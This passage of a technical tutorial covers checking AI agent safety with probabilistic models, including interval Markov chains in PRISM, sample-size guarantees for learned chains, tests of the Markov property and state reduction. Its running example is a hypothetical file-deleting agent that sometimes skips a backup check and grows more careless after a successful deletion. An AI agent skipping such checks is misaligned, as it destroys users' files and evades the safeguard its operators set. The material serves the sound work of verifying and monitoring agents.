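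A range lies between a fixed probability and an open choice. If the skip rate can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the result runs from 0% to 20%, as it did when the backup check was an open choice. Ranges can come from counts in a log or from merging similar states.

In PRISM, a range replaces the probability in front of an update. The log of the 81 runs has 1,000 working steps, and its 95% intervals lead to these two commands in the agent module:

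```
[step]   s=0 & !lost -> [0.064,0.099]:(s'=3)
                        + [0.012,0.031]:(s'=1)
                        + [0.880,0.918]:(s'=0);
[check]  s=1 -> [0.751,0.9987]:(s'=2)&(checked'=true)
                + [0.0013,0.249]:(s'=2)&(checked'=false);
```

The file still begins with `dtmc`, but because `P=?` no longer has a single answer, the modeller asks for `Pmin=?` and `Pmax=?`, which give 0.02% and 10.8%.

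PRISM computes these with robust value iteration. It works like ordinary value iteration, except that in every round it first chooses the worst probabilities within the ranges. Suppose that after two rounds the estimated probability of harm is 0.249 from "deleting", 0.0077 from "working" and 0 from "finished". To update the state "working", the program proceeds as follows:

1. It sorts the next states by their current values, with the most dangerous first: deleting, working, finished.
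2. It gives each of them its lower limit, 0.012, 0.880 and 0.064. These add up to 0.956, so 0.044 remains to be distributed.
3. It raises "deleting" to its upper limit of 0.031, which leaves 0.025.
4. It gives this remainder to "working", which rises to 0.905 and stays below its upper limit. Nothing is left for "finished".
5. It computes the new value with these probabilities: 0.031 × 0.249 + 0.905 × 0.0077 = 0.0147.

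Repeating this until the values settle gives 10.8%. For the minimum, the program sorts the states in the opposite order. Because it sorts only a few numbers in each state, ranges add little computation to a check.

Most of the 10.8% comes from the skip rate. With the narrower range from 300 test deletions, the maximum falls to 3.8%, which is still above the limit because of the other two rates. If the 300 deletions came from about 1,200 ordinary runs, the roughly 15,000 working steps in those runs would narrow the other ranges too, and the maximum would be 2.3%. If 15 of the 1,200 runs were harmful, a Clopper-Pearson interval computed directly from that count would have an upper bound of 2.03%. The interval model gives a higher figure because its maximum is calculated with all three rates at their least favourable ends at once, which is unlikely if the errors are random.

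If each of three intervals has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of them is wrong can be as high as 15%. To keep the overall confidence level at 95%, the modeller has to compute each interval at about 98.3%, which makes the intervals wider.

Before collecting any data, the modeller can find out how much uncertainty it takes to change the verdict by writing the range as `[p_skip-e, p_skip+e]` and increasing `e`. For the file-deleting agent, with the other two rates known, the verdict changes when `e` reaches about 0.032. The PRISM tutorial *Autonomous drone* uses this technique on a drone in gusty wind. The ranges get wider towards one side of the drone's grid, and the student looks for the width at which a different route becomes better.

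### When a range includes zero

Suppose a short log contains ten working steps and the agent did not finish its task in any of them. The range for the probability of finishing at each step then starts at 0. In the worst case, this probability is 0, so the agent works forever and eventually deletes a file without checking, however rarely it skips a check. The maximum probability of harm is therefore 100%.

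Suilen and colleagues avoid this by requiring that each transition is either impossible or has a lower limit above 0, which is 0.0001 in the drone model. For the file-deleting agent, with the deletion and skip rates at 0.02 and 0.05, this lower limit gives a maximum of 91%, while a lower limit of 0.001 would give 50%. The answer then depends mainly on a number that the modeller made up. A longer log solves the problem, as does a limit on the number of steps if the agent's software enforces one.

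The jump at 0 occurs in very small models too. *Qualitative reachability for open interval Markov chains* gives an example in which a state can lead to two others, each with a probability between 0 and 1. The chance of reaching the first of the two is always positive if the ranges exclude 0 and 1, but can be 0 if they include them.

### Ranges together with open choices

If the model also contains open choices, both the scheduler's choices and nature's probabilities must be resolved. PRISM's queries for interval MDPs therefore specify max or min twice, first for the scheduler and then for nature. In an example from the manual, a robot can take a fast route that succeeds with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, or a slow one that succeeds with probability 0.8. `Pmaxmin` finds the best route when nature picks the lowest probability in the range, which is the slow route with 0.8. `Pmaxmax` assumes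 that nature picks the highest, and gives the fast route with 0.9.

When the probability being checked is that of a harm, the worst case is `Pmaxmax`, in which both the scheduler and nature maximize the probability. In the version of the file-deleting agent that leaves open the choice between project and scratch files, with the skip rate between 0.13% and 24.9% and the other rates fixed, `Pmaxmax` gives 5.9% and `Pmaxmin` gives 0.03%. Someone who reused `Pmaxmin`, the cautious query in the robot example, would report 0.03% and conclude that the agent is safe.

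### Unknown rates that depend on each other

Robust value iteration chooses the worst probabilities in each state separately. This is correct only if the unknown rates in different states are independent of each other, an assumption called rectangularity. If two states share an unknown rate, the algorithm may give it a different value in each.

Suppose 7% of an agent's runs involve old files, and each of these runs calls a backup service up to twice. Each call fails with the same unknown probability *u*, between 10% and 50%. The first call requests a list of files to delete, and if it fails, the agent stops without causing harm. The second call checks the backup just before the deletion, and if it fails, the agent deletes the file anyway. The probability of harm is then 0.07 × (1 − *u*) × *u*, which is at most 1.75%, at *u* = 50%. So the agent meets the 2% limit whatever *u* is.

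In the worst case an interval model allows, the failure probability is 10% for the first call and 50% for the second. This gives 0.07 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 3.15%, which violates the specification. No real service behaves like this, since it would have to be reliable when reliability leads to danger and unreliable a moment later. The result is still a valid upper bound, but relying on it means rejecting a sound agent. A parametric model is better here because it uses the same symbol *u* for both calls.

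PRISM makes a similar assumption when two modules with ranges synchronise. It multiplies the ranges, as if the two unknown rates were unrelated. If both modules represent agents that run on the same language model, their rates probably rise and fall together.

Algorithms for dependent rates exist, but they are slow. According to Suilen and colleagues' table for models with discounted rewards, computing the value of a fixed policy takes polynomial time if the states are independent and the sets of probabilities are convex, as ranges are. Without independence, the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast on all large models.

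An agent passes through "working" about 12 times per run, and the true probabilities might change from one visit to the next. In an interval chain, such changes can't make the worst-case probability of ever reaching a label any worse, because some fixed choice of probabilities is already the worst. For this calculation, the modeller therefore doesn't need to know whether the true rates are constant or drift within their ranges.

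Suilen and colleagues also describe two other ways to represent unknown probabilities. One sets a single margin for all the transitions out of a state, instead of a margin for each. If the margin for "working" is 0.02 in total, nature can move 0.01 from "finished" to "deleting", and with a skip rate of 5% the probability of harm rises from 1.23% to 2.1%. The other is a finite list of complete models, such as one for each version of the language model that the operator may install. The modeller can find the worst case by checking each model. Finding a single policy that works well in all of them is much harder, because which model applies has to be inferred from events.

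### How an error in one state spreads

Ranges show the total effect of the uncertainty but not which rate contributes most. For that, the modeller needs the slope, or how much the final probability changes when one transition probability changes slightly. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives a first-order formula for the probability of success *R*:

R(ε) − R(0) ≈ ε · e N Δ N r

Here *r* lists the probabilities of going straight to success from each intermediate state, and *e* selects the starting state. *Q* is the table of transition probabilities among the intermediate states, Δ marks which of its entries change and in which direction, and ε is the size of the change. *N* is the inverse of *I* − *Q* and gives the average number of visits to each state. In the product, *eN* gives how often a run visits the changed state, and *Nr* gives the chance of success from the states the changed transitions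 lead to. The formula keeps *r* fixed, so any probability removed from the intermediate states goes to failure.

If "deleting" is merged into "working", the file-deleting agent has only one intermediate state. In each step it finishes with probability 0.08, causes harm with 0.001 and continues with 0.919. *N* is 1/0.081, or about 12.3 visits, and *Nr* is 0.08/0.081, or 98.8%. The slope is their product, about 12.2, so an extra 0.001 of harm probability per step adds about 1.2 percentage points to the risk of harm in a run. Solving the chain again gives the exact increase, 1.20 points.

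In the version with two intermediate states, the same formula gives the slope for the skip rate. A run visits "deleting" 0.247 times on average, so the slope is 0.247 × 98.8%, or 0.24. If the skip rate is 6% instead of 5%, the risk rises by 0.24 percentage points. An error in the rate of direct harm from "working" therefore changes the risk 50 times as much as an equal error in the skip rate. The log also has 50 times as many observations of "working", which partly makes up for this.

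The paper also proves an upper limit on the change, but this limit can be far too high because it replaces each part of the product with the largest value in any row. When the skip rate goes from 5% to 6%, the limit is more than 13 points, about 55 times the real change. The paper therefore recommends using the calculation to decide which changes to an agent deserve a new round of tests, rather than to replace the tests.

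### A guarantee for the whole learned chain

Wang and colleagues, who built ProbGuard, go further and ask how long a log must be to guarantee the accuracy of everything computed from the chain. They use the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard. Under this standard, logs of the required length must, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, produce a chain whose probability of satisfying the specification is within ε of the true one. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the result is within 10 percentage points of the truth for at least 95% of such logs.

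ProbGuard keeps collecting runs until every state *i* has enough recorded visits *nᵢ*:

nᵢ ≥ (1.1 B)² × (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ′) × [1/4 − (maxⱼ |1/2 − nᵢⱼ/nᵢ| − 2ε/3)²]

Each factor covers a different source of difficulty:

- 2/ε² is the price of accuracy. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many visits.
- ln(2/δ′) is the price of confidence, with δ′ = δ divided by the number of states. The division is needed because the estimates for all states have to be right at once. It costs little, since the logarithm grows slowly.
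- The square brackets measure how unpredictable the next step is. If two next states are equally likely, the value is close to its maximum of 1/4, and if one next state dominates, it is much smaller. The term 2ε/3 allows for the fact that *nᵢⱼ*/*nᵢ* is itself only an estimate.
- *B* is the conditioning number, which says how strongly errors in single transitions can grow on their way to the final result. It plays the same role as the slope in the previous formula and enters as a square.

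For the state "deleting" in the four-state chain, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the last three factors give 105 visits. In the best case, *B* = 1, the total is 127 visits, or about 510 runs. But an error of 10 percentage points is too large for checking a 2% limit. Separating 1.23% from 2% requires ε to be at most 0.0077, which takes about 10,800 visits, or 44,000 runs. The exact interval for the skip rate needed only 300 visits because it relies on the chain's known structure and on skips being rare, whereas the general formula has to hold for any chain and every specification of the kind it covers.

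In the household tasks, Wang and colleagues found conditioning numbers between 1.0 and 481. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the required number of runs ranged from 530 to about 100,000. In the driving scenarios, the conditioning number was between 10⁷ and 10⁸, so the first factor in the required number of runs alone exceeds 10¹⁴. The conditioning number is this large because the car almost always stays in the same state from one step to the next. If an exit from a state has a true probability of 0.00001 per step, an error of 0.00001 can double that probability or reduce it to zero, which completely changes the chain's long-term prediction.

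Wang and colleagues therefore gave up the general guarantee for driving. They used plain frequencies instead of smoothed ones and kept a guarantee only for the probability of reaching a violation, the one quantity the monitor uses. This requires 185 to 1,016 runs. Hoeffding's bound gives the same lower figure for estimating any single probability by counting, without a model: ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 0.1²) = 184.4, which rounds up to 185. The match makes sense because a chain fitted to complete runs with plain frequencies reproduces the recorded share of violations. For the starting state, the narrower guarantee is about as strong as one from counting the violations in the log.

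### What 30 runs can show

Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs, far fewer than any of these figures. They wanted to test whether the monitor gives useful warnings with little data, and they could do so without any guarantee about the chain.

By Hoeffding's bound, a probability estimated by counting over 30 runs can be wrong by 25 percentage points at 95% confidence. In the driving tests, raising the threshold from 30% to 50% increased the false-alarm rate from 0% to 75%. That 20-point change in threshold is smaller than the possible estimation error, so there is little reason to expect a threshold chosen on one set of 30 runs to have the same false-alarm rate on another. Estimates are even less certain for states that runs seldom visit.

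With 30 runs, a modeller can show that an agent exceeds the 2% limit but cannot show that it meets the limit, unless the environment itself prevents the harm. If the file-deleting agent causes harm in 3 of 30 runs, the 95% interval for the probability of harm starts at 2.1%, so the agent fails the specification. If it causes no harm in 30 runs, the interval extends up to 11.6%. Calculating the probability of harm from the chain does not help much, because 30 runs contain only about seven deletions. Even if the agent skips no checks in those deletions, the upper bound on the skip rate is 41%, and the probability of harm can be as high as 9.3%.

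A longer log would close this gap but not all others. Wang and colleagues point out that their guarantee covers only estimation errors. If the abstract states leave out something that affects the agent's next step, the chain can be wrong by any amount, no matter how many runs it was learned from. The confidence intervals and the interval models have the same weakness, because their ranges are for the transition probabilities of a chain that may have the wrong states.

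## Whether the model's states carry enough of the past

A chain has the wrong states if they leave out part of the past that affects the next step. The present state is then not enough to predict the next one, so the chain lacks the Markov property.

A complete description of an agent has the Markov property. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) defines an agent by a set of states, a function that turns each state into a prompt, and a function that computes the next state from only the current state and the language model's answer. Each state contains everything the agent's software has stored, including the whole transcript if the agent rereads it. The property can fail when the modeller replaces this state with a label such as "working".

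Researchers disagree about how to deal with this. The pipeline in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* fits a chain over observable labels, then tests whether those labels carry enough of the past. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues instead infer hidden states from how runs continue. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, argue that an agent's memory design determines what kind of automaton can describe it, which an engineer can work out before recording any runs.

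Some evidence suggests that language models depend on more than the last step. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) labels each turn of a conversation by whether the language model showed a certain behaviour, then measures how much more likely the behaviour is after *k* turns in a row that showed it than after *k* − 1 such turns preceded by one that did not. If the labels had the Markov property, this difference would be zero for every *k* above 1. The difference drops sharply from *k* = 1 to *k* = 2 and 3, so the last turn matters most, but the paper still recommends considering several earlier turns.

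### An agent that grows careless

Suppose the file-deleting agent skips the backup check with probability 0.05 until it has completed one checked deletion. Because nothing went wrong, it then skips the check with probability 0.3 for the rest of the run. The rates of finishing and deleting stay the same.

The model now needs two copies of "working" and "deleting", one for each mode. Let *q* be the probability of harm for a careless agent at work and *p* the probability for a careful one:

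q = 0.02(0.30 + 0.70q) + 0.90q, so q = 0.006/0.086 = 6.98%

p = 0.02(0.05 + 0.95q) + 0.90p, so p = 0.2(0.05 + 0.95q) = 1/43 = 2.33%

Every run starts in the careful mode, so the true probability of harm is 2.33%, which is over the 2% limit. The original chain, with its single "working" state and a skip rate of 5%, gives 1.23%, so the agent wrongly passes. A modeller could easily get that 5% by testing the agent in fresh sessions with one file to delete in each.

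### Why pooled counts give the right overall risk

Now suppose the modeller has a log of 8,600 complete runs and doesn't know about the two modes. If the log matches the true probabilities exactly, it contains these deletions:

| Deletions | Number | Skipped checks | Skip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| first in their run | 1,720 | 86 | 5% |
| later in their run | 380 | 114 | 30% |
| all, pooled | 2,100 | 200 | 9.5% |

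The pooled chain has one "working" state and a skip rate of 9.5%. Its probability of harm is again exactly 1/43, or 2.33%, although the chain does not correctly describe the agent's behavior.

As with the log of 81 runs, the chain reproduces the recorded share of harmed runs because the agent enters "working" as often as it leaves it. The log records 105,000 entries: 8,600 at the start of a run, 1,900 after a checked deletion and 94,500 from "working" itself. It also records 105,000 exits: 8,400 to finish, 2,100 to delete and 94,500 to continue working. The same balance holds for any state that a run must eventually leave, whatever the modeller merged into it.

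Let *v*ₛ be the number of visits to state *s* in the log, *a*ₜ the number of runs that start in state *t*, and *n*ₛₜ the number of moves from *s* to *t*. The learned probability of moving from *s* to *t* is *n*ₛₜ/*v*ₛ. The visits that the chain predicts for the same number of runs must satisfy

vₜ = aₜ + Σₛ vₛ × (nₛₜ/vₛ)

On the right, *v*ₛ cancels, which leaves the number of times that runs in the log started in *t* or moved there. The logged visits therefore solve the chain's equations, and they are the only solution if every state can lead to the end of a run. So the chain predicts 200 arrivals in "harmed" per 8,600 runs because the log contains 200, and this argument does not involve the modes.

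The argument holds only if the runs are complete. If logging stopped after the first deletion of each run, the log would contain only careful deletions, and the model would again give 1.23%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* counts the observed moves of runs that were cut short, and notes that many such runs can distort the estimated rates of success and failure.

The logged runs must also start in the same situation as the runs the model is meant to predict. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes memory within a task from memory that lasts across tasks. If the file-deleting agent stores its carelessness in memory that lasts across tasks, each run turns a careful agent into a careless one with probability 0.2 × 0.95 = 19%. After 11 runs, about 90% of agents are careless, and each of their later runs has a 6.98% probability of harm. If a freshly installed agent performed each logged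 run, the probability of harm per run estimated from the log would still be 2.33%.

### What the pooled model cannot predict

After one checked deletion, the true risk is 6.98%, but the pooled chain still gives 2.33% because the chain returns to the same "working" state. For a careless agent about to delete another file, the true risk is 34.9% and the pooled chain gives 11.6%. A monitor that uses the pooled chain would underestimate the risk by a factor of three in the runs where it is greatest.

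The pooled chain also mispredicts the effect of changes. If a person checks the backup before the first deletion of every run, harm can come only from later deletions, when the agent is already careless. The true risk falls to 0.2 × 6.98% = 1.40%, but the pooled chain predicts 0.47%.

The tasks may also change. If they take longer, so that the agent finishes with probability 0.04 per working step instead of 0.08, the true risk is 5.80%. The pooled chain gives 4.55% because it still uses the 9.5% skip rate, which was an average for the old tasks, where 18% of deletions came later in a run. With longer tasks this share rises to 29%, and the true average skip rate is 12.3%.

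| Question | True risk | Pooled chain |
|---|---|---|
| from the start of a run | 2.33% | 2.33% |
| after one checked deletion | 6.98% | 2.33% |
| with a person checking the first deletion | 1.40% | 0.47% |
| with longer tasks | 5.80% | 4.55% |

Agreement on the overall rate therefore does not validate a model. Comparing the chain's 2.33% with the log's 2.33% only compares the log with itself. Using a separate set of runs guards against sampling error, but a chain with badly chosen states would pass that check too.

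### Testing whether the labels are enough

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* accepts a chain only if it passes two tests. One is a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the number of steps that successful runs take. For each number of steps, it compares the share of successful runs in the log that had finished by then with the share the chain predicts, and finds the largest gap between the two. It rejects the chain if chance would produce a gap that large at most 5% of the time.

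The other test concerns order. In a first-order chain, the next state depends only on the present one, while in a second-order chain it also depends on the one before. The second-order chain always fits the log at least as well, since it has more probabilities to adjust, so the test charges it for them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

Δ = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probabilities that the two chains assign to the log, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the numbers of free probabilities in each chain. The pipeline keeps the first-order chain if Δ is positive. With five intermediate states and two final ones, a first-order chain has 30 free probabilities and a second-order chain has 150, so the pipeline chooses the second-order chain only if ℓ₂ exceeds ℓ₁ by more than 120.

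The researchers tried both tests on simulated logs, starting with 15 sets of runs from a second-order chain, for which any first-order chain is wrong. The timing test rejected none of the 15, while the order test rejected all of them, with Δ between −1,540 and −1,310. Very different sequences of steps can have similar lengths, so the timing test alone is a weak safeguard. The pipeline accepted all 30 sets generated from a first-order chain.

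The careless agent would probably pass both tests. In the four-state chain, the state before "deleting" is always "working", so looking one step further back cannot separate a first deletion from a later one. The step after a deletion doesn't help either, because the agent finishes, deletes and continues at the same rates in both modes. The second-order chain therefore fits better only by chance, and the order test nearly always keeps the first-order chain. In the timing test, the predicted and true curves differ by less than 0.01 everywhere, but with 500 successful runs the test rejects the chain only when the gap is about 0.06 or more.

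A more direct test splits the counts by a fact about the past, such as whether the run already contained a deletion. With 400 runs, the log contains about 80 first deletions, four of them with skipped checks, and 18 later deletions, five of them with skipped checks. If the skip rate were the same for both groups, a difference at least this large in this direction would occur only about 1% of the time. This test can find the problem with far less data than a general test, but only if the modeller thinks to split by earlier deletions. Removing the working steps from the log before running the order test would also help, because the entry just before a later deletion would then be the earlier deletion.

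Runs can also differ from one another in hidden ways. To detect this, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests repeating each task several times and checking whether the attempts all succeed together more often than independent runs would. For example, if half the tasks always succeed and the other half succeed 50% of the time, 75% of all runs succeed. Three independent runs would all succeed 42% of the time, but three attempts at the same task all succeed 56% of the time. A gap like this means the attempts share something the chain does not represent, such as the difficulty of the task.

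Reproducing the sequences in new runs is even weaker evidence that a model's states carry enough of the past. *Automata from Agent Traces* merges all the runs of a dataset into one finite-state machine. On twelve public datasets, the machines have between 7 and 43 states and replay unseen runs with a fitness of at least 0.997, where 1 is perfect. This suggests that a few dozen states can capture which steps follow which. But the four-state chain of the file-deleting agent can also replay every run of the careless agent, because carelessness changes how often the agent skips a check and not which steps are possible.

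### Memory design and the kind of automaton

Koohestani, Li and colleagues start from the agent's software instead of its logs. They classify an agent by the memory that its software lets it keep from one step to the next:

| Memory kept between steps | Suitable model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a fixed amount | finite Markov chain or MDP | a workflow with a fixed set of steps |
| a stack of any depth | pushdown model | a manager that delegates subtasks, which may delegate further |
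| unlimited notes or files, read in any order | Turing machine | an agent that writes files and rereads them without limit |

A pushdown model has finitely many states and a stack, which is a list where the program can add or remove items only at the top. Algorithms exist that compute how likely such a model is to reach harm. For the last class, no algorithm can determine for every agent whether harm is reachable at all.

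An agent's class depends on its settings as well as its design. An agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls fits a finite model if it can reread only a fixed amount of its history, but falls into the last class if it can accumulate notes without limit. Several agents with fixed memory together form a finite system, but the system can become infinite if they share an unlimited store. A step limit, a token budget or a storage quota can make it finite again. Most operators impose at least one of these limits, so the size of the model is usually the more serious difficulty.

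A finite model may exist and still be far too large to build. A language model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, has a fixed length, so it has finitely many possible contents. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a window of only 1,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ of them. The modeller has to merge nearly all these contents, and the classification does not identify which ones are safe to merge.

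Koohestani, Li and colleagues require that merged situations allow the same moves. The careful and the careless agent meet this condition, because both can finish, continue, check or skip the check. The condition is enough to find out what an agent can ever do, but not to calculate how likely it is. For that, the moves must also have the same probabilities in each merged situation. In discussing limitations, the researchers warn of a related danger, that a model may be unsound if it omits variables that influence the agent's actions.

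### Adding the missing past

**A history variable** is the simplest remedy if the modeller knows which past event matters. For the careless agent, it takes one Boolean in the PRISM model and a skip rate that depends on it:

```
const double p_late = 0.30;   // skip rate after a checked deletion
formula skip = careless ? p_late : p_skip;

// in module agent
careless : bool init false;

[check]  s=1 -> 1-skip:(s'=2)&(checked'=true)
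                + skip:(s'=2)&(checked'=false);
[delete] s=2 -> (s'=0)&(checked'=false)&(careless'=checked);
```

The last assignment reads the old value of `checked`, so the agent becomes careless after a checked deletion. An unchecked deletion sets the variable to false, which has no effect on the result because the run is over. PRISM now returns 2.33%. The number of reachable states rises from 6 to 11, and the four-state table would grow to six rows.

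A yes-or-no variable at most doubles the number of states, whereas remembering the last *k* labels can multiply it with each additional label. For the careless agent, such a window is a poor substitute for the variable. The agent takes about ten working steps between deletions on average, and a window must go back 30 steps to include the previous deletion in 95% of cases. A window of that length can contain more than a million different sequences of "working" and "deleting".

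History variables also leave less data for estimating each rate. Only about 18 of the deletions in 400 runs come after an earlier one, and with five skips among them, the 95% interval for the careless skip rate runs from 9.7% to 53.5%. The modeller replaces a precise but wrong average with two rates, and the more dangerous one is poorly known. With a short log, it may be better to keep the variable and give the model the whole interval, or to keep one state and leave the choice between the two modes open.

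A monitor automaton records the relevant past outside the agent's model. It reads the labels of each step and changes its state by fixed rules. The checker then works on the product of the two, where each state pairs a chain state with a monitor state. Wang and colleagues use such a product for traffic rules with deadlines. A monitor that counts down a 100-step deadline has 103 states, including one for a violation, so its product with an eight-state chain can have up to 824 states.

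But the product records the past only as far as the specification needs it. The probabilities still come from the chain, which Wang and colleagues learn before adding the monitor. Suppose 95 of 100 cars move off 10 steps after the light turns green and the other five take 200 steps, so that 5% miss a deadline of 100 steps. The log contains 1,950 waiting steps and 100 departures, so a chain with one "waiting" state has a departure probability of 5.1% per step. In the product, a car waits longer than 100 steps with probability 0.949¹⁰⁰, or about 0.5%. The monitor counts the steps correctly, but the model understates the violation rate about tenfold. The balance of flows does not prevent this error, because "violation" was not one of the states when the modeller counted the transitions.

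To fix this, the modeller has to run the monitor over the log, then count transitions separately for each pair of model state and monitor state. For the careless agent, a two-state monitor would record whether a checked deletion has occurred, and the product would have eight states, or six if the modeller merges the final states. With a 100-step countdown, separate counts spread the log over about a hundred times as many rows, so the modeller would normally group the countdown into a few stages.

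Alergia merges states by their future behaviour, which suits a modeller who does not know which event matters. It can find the same six states without the modeller specifying carelessness, but it needs a longer log. Under its test with α = 0.05, the log must contain about 1,440 runs to keep first and later deletions separate, even if the algorithm has already grouped all other steps correctly.

| Remedy | States for the careless agent | What it requires |
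|---|---|---|
| history variable | 6 | knowing the event, and enough data after it |
| window of the last 30 labels | over 1 million | far more data than any log is likely to contain |
| product with a monitor | 8 | knowing the event, and separate counts for each pair of states |
| merging by future behaviour | 6 | about 1,440 runs or more |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends dividing the log into segments or adding features to the steps when a test rejects the chain. Splitting by task length, for instance, would give each group of tasks its own skip rate and correct most of the error for longer tasks. It would not correct the risk after a checked deletion, because each segment would still mix careful and careless deletions. The paper leaves two richer kinds of model to future work: hidden Markov models, which include states that the log does not show, and semi-Markov models, which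 let the chance of leaving a state depend on how long the agent has been in it. Modeling the waiting cars requires a semi-Markov model.

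## Which details can be left out without changing the answer

Any way of adding missing history to a model increases its number of states. A variable that records a past event can double the number, and a countdown to a deadline can multiply it by a hundred. The checker solves one equation per state, so a modeller who adds such variables has to remove states elsewhere. Some details can be left out without changing the answer. Leaving out others gives a range instead of a single number, or a wrong number with no warning.

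### Ten files and 35 million states

The four-state chain does not track individual files. Suppose a modeller wants to add them, for a folder of ten. Each file is still in the folder, deleted after a backup check, or deleted without one. The agent is working, deleting or finished, and a counter records the number of steps from 0 to 200. The variables then allow

3¹⁰ × 3 × 201 = 35,606,547

combinations of values, and a run that continues after a loss can reach most of them. An eleventh file triples the number to about 107 million.

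Published models grow just as fast. *Lifted Model Checking for Relational MDPs* (Yang, Raskin and De Raedt, 2021) cites the blocks world, a standard planning problem in which an agent moves blocks between stacks. It has 501 states with five blocks and over 58 million with ten. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) models an electric taxi that must deliver a passenger before its battery runs out. The model has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid, about 8,200 on a 10 × 10 grid and about 10 million on a 100 × 100 grid.

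The folder model becomes much smaller if the modeller counts the files in each status and ignores which file is which. In PRISM, two integers replace the ten separate variables: the number of files still in the folder and the number deleted after a check. The rest of the ten files are lost, so their number needs no variable. Ten files can be divided among three statuses in only 66 ways.

| Model of the folder | States |
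|---|---|
| ten separate files, with step counter | 35,606,547 |
| files counted by status, with step counter | 39,798 |
| files counted by status, no step counter | 198 |

Counting is exact if the files are interchangeable, meaning that swapping any two of them changes no probability and no label. The agent must be equally likely to pick each remaining file, and its chance of skipping the check must be the same for every file. The specification must not single out a file either, so it can be "no file is lost" but not "`thesis.tex` is not lost". A language model reads file names, so the modeller needs evidence that it treats the files as interchangeable. If the agent treats project files and scratch files differently, the modeller can count each kind separately. With five of each, there are 21 × 21 = 441 combinations of counts, and the model has 1,323 states without the counter.

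Yang and colleagues automate this kind of reasoning. Their checker describes a state with placeholders, such as "some block A lies on some block B", so one description covers every arrangement that fits it. If a specification treats all blocks alike, only the heights of the stacks matter, and ten blocks can form only 42 combinations of heights.

Dropping the counter leaves the answer unchanged if no guard, probability or label depends on it, because the 201 copies of each state then behave identically. A specification with a time limit does not need the counter either. For `F<=200`, the checker performs 200 rounds of value iteration on the 198 states.

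If the agent's software stops each run after 20 working steps, a guard depends on the step counter. This cut-off lowers the probability of harm in the original four-state chain from 1.23% to 1.01%, so a model without the counter overstates the risk, which is the safer error. If the skip rate changes during a session, removing the counter can make the estimate too high or too low.

Leaving out a detail can also be harmless if it changes the answer only slightly. As the hand-written model showed, the number of files barely affects the probability of losing at least one. With ten files, that probability differs from the probability for an unlimited folder by less than one part in ten million. A modeller who cares only about the first loss can therefore go back to the four-state chain.

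### Merging states that behave alike

Counting files and dropping the counter are two cases of a general rule, probabilistic bisimulation, also known as lumping. It divides the states into blocks that the checker can treat as single states. In a Markov chain, the division must meet two conditions:

- All states in a block have the same labels.
- All states in a block have the same total probability of moving into each block. For two states *s* and *s′* in one block and any block *B*, Σ P(s, t) = Σ P(s′, t), where both sums run over the states *t* in *B*.

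For MDPs, *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Chadha and Viswanathan, 2008) treats two states as equivalent if, for each choice in either state, the other has a choice with the same total probability of moving to each group of equivalent states. Merging equivalent states gives a smaller model with the same answer to every PCTL specification, including those with step limits.

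An algorithm called partition refinement finds the largest possible blocks:

1. Put all states with the same labels into one block.
2. For each state, add up the probabilities of moving into each block.
3. Split every block whose states have different totals.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no block splits.

Suppose the modeller forgot to reset `checked` after a deletion in the PRISM model of the file-deleting agent. The model then has nine reachable states instead of six, because "working", "deciding to delete" and "finished" each appear twice, once for each value of `checked`. The algorithm finds the duplicates:

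| Round | Difference that causes the split | New block | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | the label "harm" | harmed | 2 |
| 1 | chance of moving to "harmed": 1 or 0 | ready to delete without a check | 3 |
| 2 | chance of moving to that block: 0.05 or 0 | both copies of "deciding to delete" | 4 |
| 3 | chance of deciding to delete: 0.02 or 0 | both copies of "working" | 5 |
| 4 | chance of returning to work: 1 or 0 | ready to delete after a check | 6 |

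Both copies of "finished" remain in the last block. No block splits in round 5, so the six blocks are the six states of the model with the reset.

*Reduction Methods on Probabilistic Control-flow Programs for Reliability Analysis* (2020) describes how a program can make such reductions from the PRISM text alone. Its methods use a variable's live range, the part of the program in which a later step may still read its value. For example, the value of `checked` no longer matters after the deletion. The reduced model is bisimilar to the original for every specification about the variables that the methods do not change. Working from the text is an advantage because most bisimulation algorithms need the complete model first, so they cannot run if the computer cannot hold, for example, 35 million states.

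### Removing steps in between

Bisimulation preserves the timing of every step, which many specifications don't require. *Out of Control* (Winkler, Lehmann and Katoen, 2020) illustrates this with a gambler who tosses a coin each round. The gambler loses a token on tails, and on heads tosses again and either loses one token or wins two. The model needs a state for "waiting for the second toss" at every budget, and bisimulation can merge only the two winning states at the end. But if only the probability of winning matters, a single step that loses one token with probability 3/4 and wins two with probability 1/4 can replace both tosses, which halves the number of states.

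The program by Winkler and colleagues, which is part of Storm, finds such shortcuts in PRISM and JANI models. It treats a variable with few values as a marker of the current position in the program. It then looks for positions that cannot lead straight back to themselves and cannot satisfy the specification, and removes them by multiplying the probabilities along each path through them. In the file-deleting agent, the positions `s=1` and `s=2` qualify once the two modules have been joined into one. A single command for the working state remains:

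```
[] s=0 & !lost -> 0.08:(s'=3) + 0.001:(lost'=true) + 0.919:true;
```

The model now has three states, and the probability of ever reaching harm is still 1.23%. A specification such as `F<=20` would need the original model because runs now take fewer steps. The result is also harder for a reader to check because the backup check is hidden in the 0.001.

In tests, the method removed up to 80% of the states. One model of unreliable logic gates shrank from 930 to 207 states. Removing positions can increase the number of commands, exponentially in the worst case, so the program stops when it estimates that the next removal would add too many.

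### Merging states that behave differently

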